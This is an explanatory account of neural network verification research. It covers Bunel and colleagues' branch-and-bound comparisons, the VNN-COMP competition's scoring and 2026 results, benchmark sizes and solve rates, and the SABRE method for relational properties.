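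MIPplanet clearly performed best. Bunel and colleagues explain why their own methods struggled but say less about why MIPplanet did so well. One likely reason is that its subproblems are quick to solve on small networks. Another is that general mixed-integer solvers search for implications between their 0-or-1 variables, and here each ReLU in one copy must have the same state as the matching ReLU in the other. Bunel and colleagues expected MIPplanet to fall behind on large networks with correlated layers and suggested BaBSRL for those, but did not test this. They also caution that random weights may not resemble those of trained networks.

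### Inputs, width and margin

PCAMNIST makes it possible to change one feature of a problem at a time. Its networks classify handwritten digits as odd or even, using the leading principal components of each image, the weighted sums of pixels that vary most across the data. The standard problem has 10 inputs, 4 layers of 25 units and a property that is true with a margin of 1,000.

Problems took longer when the network had more inputs or wider layers, which contain more ReLUs. Both true and false properties were much harder to decide when their margins were near 0 than when they were large, which made them easy. Most methods followed the same trends, which suggests that some properties are inherently hard. MIPplanet's times varied less regularly, perhaps because Gurobi changes its strategy with the size of the problem.

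Only the margin experiment isolates the effect of the variable it changes, because changing the margin doesn't change the network's weights. Changing the number of inputs or the width requires training a new network, which may differ in other ways. For example, the network with 5 inputs classified 87.3% of test digits correctly, compared with 98.64% for the network with all 784. There are only 27 problems in total, and Bunel and colleagues warn against generalising from them.

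### What the reviewers wanted

One of the three NeurIPS reviewers of the 2018 paper by Bunel and colleagues was lukewarm and objected most strongly to Gurobi's invalid counterexamples, which affected about 12% of the CollisionDetection properties. The reviewer had never heard of an error rate that high and asked whether an output of exactly 0 counted as a violation. Some of the mixed-integer encodings did fail for this reason. The 2020 paper doesn't fully resolve the issue for BlackBox, because its main results include several invalid counterexamples from BlackBox, while an appendix lists BlackBox among the methods that solved all 500 properties.

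The same reviewer found the novelty limited, since the search loop is standard in optimisation and only its application to neural networks was new. The reviewer also doubted that Reluplex belongs in the family, because repairing violated constraints one at a time looks more like local search. Another reviewer asked for many more splitting rules and recommended SCIP, a fast solver written in C that has many of them built in. The remaining reviewer was the most positive but wanted larger networks.

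The 2020 paper met the request for larger networks with the two convolutional classifiers. It also added BaBSR, BaBSRL, the TwinStream data and comparisons with ERAN and Neurify. It only partly met the request for more splitting rules, because BaBSR and BaBSRL share a single new score and the experiments did not use SCIP. Later work on learned scores, filtered smart branching and lookahead provided the wider comparison.

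### The verification competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers every year at VNN-COMP. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) reports that the networks and properties grew larger and more complex each year from 2020 to 2022. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025, on 25 benchmarks. In July 2026, Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools from 11 teams on 30 benchmarks, with 553 networks and 3,618 instances in total. An instance is one network, one property and one time limit.

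The organisers run every tool themselves, on rented machines that cost the same. Each team chooses between a machine with 64 virtual processor cores and one with fewer cores and a graphics processor. Ten of the 13 tools used a graphics processor, and the other three finished ninth, eleventh and twelfth.

A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing for a timeout. The organisers then divide each tool's points on a benchmark by the highest total any tool achieved there and multiply by 100. A tool's final score is the sum of these results over all benchmarks. Participants vote on which benchmarks go into the regular track, and the rest form an extended track that also counts.

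These were the leading tools in 2026. A zonotope is a symmetric polytope, and a star set is a more general way to describe a polytope. Both are easy to propagate through an affine layer.

| Place | Tool | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | branch and bound with backward passes, split multipliers and cutting planes |
| 2 | vibecheck | branch and bound on a graphics processor, with several kinds of bounds |
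| 3 | PyRAT | zonotopes, with splits on inputs for small networks and on ReLUs for large ones |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | satisfiability search with learned conflicts and bounds on the network |
| 5 | NNV | output sets from star sets, refined step by step |
| 6 | CORA | zonotopes, with splits on inputs and hidden units together |
| 7 | Bright | branch and bound on a graphics processor |

The top three tools all use branch and bound, though NeuralSAT does so only in the broad sense in which Bunel and colleagues count Planet as a branch-and-bound method. Two lower-ranked tools, ACT and Agate, also use it. The runner-up's developers, at Stony Brook University, had the coding assistant Claude Code write the tool over two months.

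Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, built SuperSimple to see how far simple techniques go. It tries an adversarial attack, then one CROWN bound, then a bound with tuned slopes, and never splits. It still finished ninth, ahead of two tools that split.

### How large the networks are

The competition covers a wide range of sizes. The table shows some of its benchmarks, with the number of inputs that can vary.

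| Benchmark | Parameters | Varying inputs | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 |
| Image generators with a discriminator | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 21 |
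| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 |

VGG-16 is more than 800 times the size of the larger digit classifier of 2020, which had about 166,000 parameters. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's ReLUs in one state. The image generators have only five varying inputs, each confined to a small range. The vision transformers are among the smallest networks in the table, but they were included because they are hard to verify. The α,β-CROWN team made them shallow and narrow and replaced one of their standard layers with a simpler one so that verifying them might be feasible.

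(Counts of parameters also differ between sources. Davis and colleagues give 14.4 to 31.6 million for their CIFAR and TinyImageNet networks, several times the competition's figures for networks on similar data.)

Progress is easiest to see on ACAS Xu, because the networks have not changed since 2017. Reluplex needed two hours per property to reach 79% in the 2020 study. The competition allows 116 seconds. In the clipping experiments described earlier, α,β-CROWN needed less than five minutes for the whole benchmark, although it ran on a graphics processor instead of a single core.

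### How much current tools solve

Verifying image classifiers is much further from being solved. Davis and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN with lookahead on a high-end graphics processor, with time limits of 200 to 450 seconds per property. The counts below include both proofs and counterexamples.

| Network | Properties | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 112 | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 72 | 60 | 83.3% |
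| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 200 | 83 | 41.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 200 | 93 | 46.5% |
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 200 | 141 | 70.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 130 | 65.0% |

That is 619 of 1,072 properties, or 58%. These shares depend heavily on how the test sets were built. For example, the α,β-CROWN team removed every image that plain CROWN could prove robust from the competition's CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, so a verifier's share over all images would be higher.

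The results depend just as much on how the network was trained. For a new benchmark in 2026, Kaulen trained six image classifiers with recent methods that make robustness easier to prove, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It settled 95% of the 60,000 properties. The other 2,994 timed out, using about 830 hours of computing time.

Such training makes a network less accurate. The smaller of the two CIFAR-10 networks trained for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel labels 83.54% of images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 66.04%. The corresponding network for changes of up to 8/255 labels only 57.19% correctly, and robustness was proved for 35.49%. Widening the network for 2/255 raised its accuracy to 85.37%, but timeouts rose from 658 to 1,433 and the share of images proved robust fell to 60.28%. Kaulen concludes that verification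 is becoming a major bottleneck for this kind of training, since a more robust network is of limited use if proving its robustness is impractical.

### Reading a competition score

A tool scores 100 on a benchmark if no other tool earned more points, even if it solved only a few instances. If the best tool earns 600 of 2,000 possible points and another earns 450, they score 100 and 75.

Summing scores over benchmarks also favors tools that enter many of them. Bright supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks and entered 11 benchmarks, yet it finished seventh, ahead of n2v, which entered all 30. Bright might serve a user with a convolutional ReLU network better than its rank suggests. The ranking also doesn't show much about speed, because a proof in 2 seconds scores the same as one in 100, and a property that would take ten minutes usually counts as unsolved.

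Wrong proofs are hard to detect because nobody knows the right answer to most instances. The organisers count "holds" as correct unless some tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof would earn full points if every tool missed the counterexample. Two benchmarks test for false proofs. SoundnessBench contains properties with deliberately hidden counterexamples that standard attacks tend to miss. SAT ReLU turns 100 random logical formulas, half of them known to be satisfiable, into networks, much like the 3-SAT construction at the start of this account.

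Another benchmark shows how much the difficulty of verification depends on how a network is written. ReluSplitter rewrites a network to compute the same function with more unfixed ReLUs, which makes a property take longer to prove without changing whether it holds.

### Properties that compare two runs

Nearly all of these experiments concern one run of a network at a time. In 2026 the competition added a few benchmarks that need the newer VNN-LIB 2.0 format, including 50 instances about monotonicity in ACAS Xu. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the splitting step to properties like monotonicity, which involve more than one run. Its example is global robustness, which requires that if two inputs differ by at most ε in every coordinate, the outputs differ by at most δ.

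A verifier can run two copies of the network and split on individual ReLUs as usual. Fukuda and colleagues' tool, SABRE, splits on the difference between the copies instead. Let Δz be the difference between the inputs of a ReLU in the two copies, and Δh the difference between its outputs. If Δz lies between −1 and 1, the relaxation is

(Δz − 1)/2 ≤ Δh ≤ (Δz + 1)/2.

At Δz = 0, this allows Δh to be anything from −0.5 to 0.5, although equal inputs always give equal outputs. Splitting at Δz = 0 removes that error. In the part where Δz ≥ 0, for example, the limits become 0 ≤ Δh ≤ Δz.

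Some uncertainty remains after the split. Raising a ReLU's input from −1 to −0.5 leaves its output at 0, while raising it from 1 to 1.5 increases its output by 0.5. Δz is 0.5 in both cases, so its sign doesn't distinguish them. SABRE is therefore incomplete, even if it splits on every difference in the network.

Fukuda and colleagues tested the method on 817 problems, with networks of 305 to 9,518 units and time limits between seven minutes and two hours. Every search began with RaVeN, an existing verifier that bounds the differences without splitting. The table's last two columns count the problems that splitting solved after RaVeN failed. For splits on individual ReLUs, the table gives results for the better of two selection rules.

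| Data set | Problems | RaVeN alone | Added by individual splits | Added by SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 12 | 67 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 27 | 54 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 8 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 31 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 24 | 33 |

SABRE raised the total from 115 to 319, or 39% of the problems. On ACAS Xu, splitting on randomly chosen differences added 44 problems over individual splits, and SABRE's selection rule, an extension of BaBSR's score, added another 23. Most of the advantage there therefore came from splitting on differences, whichever way they were chosen. The term "global" applies only loosely to the image networks, because both inputs have to stay within 12/256 of the same image.

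On CIFAR-10, which method solved more problems depended on how far apart the two inputs could be. Individual splits solved 16 problems and SABRE solved 5 when ε was 1/256, but SABRE solved 8 and individual splits solved 4 when ε was 3/256. When the inputs are almost equal, the differences inside the network already have tight bounds, so splitting on them gains little. The CIFAR-10 network also has many more unfixed ReLUs than the others, so each split has less effect. A search could use both kinds of split, but SABRE splits only on differences because a hard problem usually has more of them than SABRE can try within the time limit.
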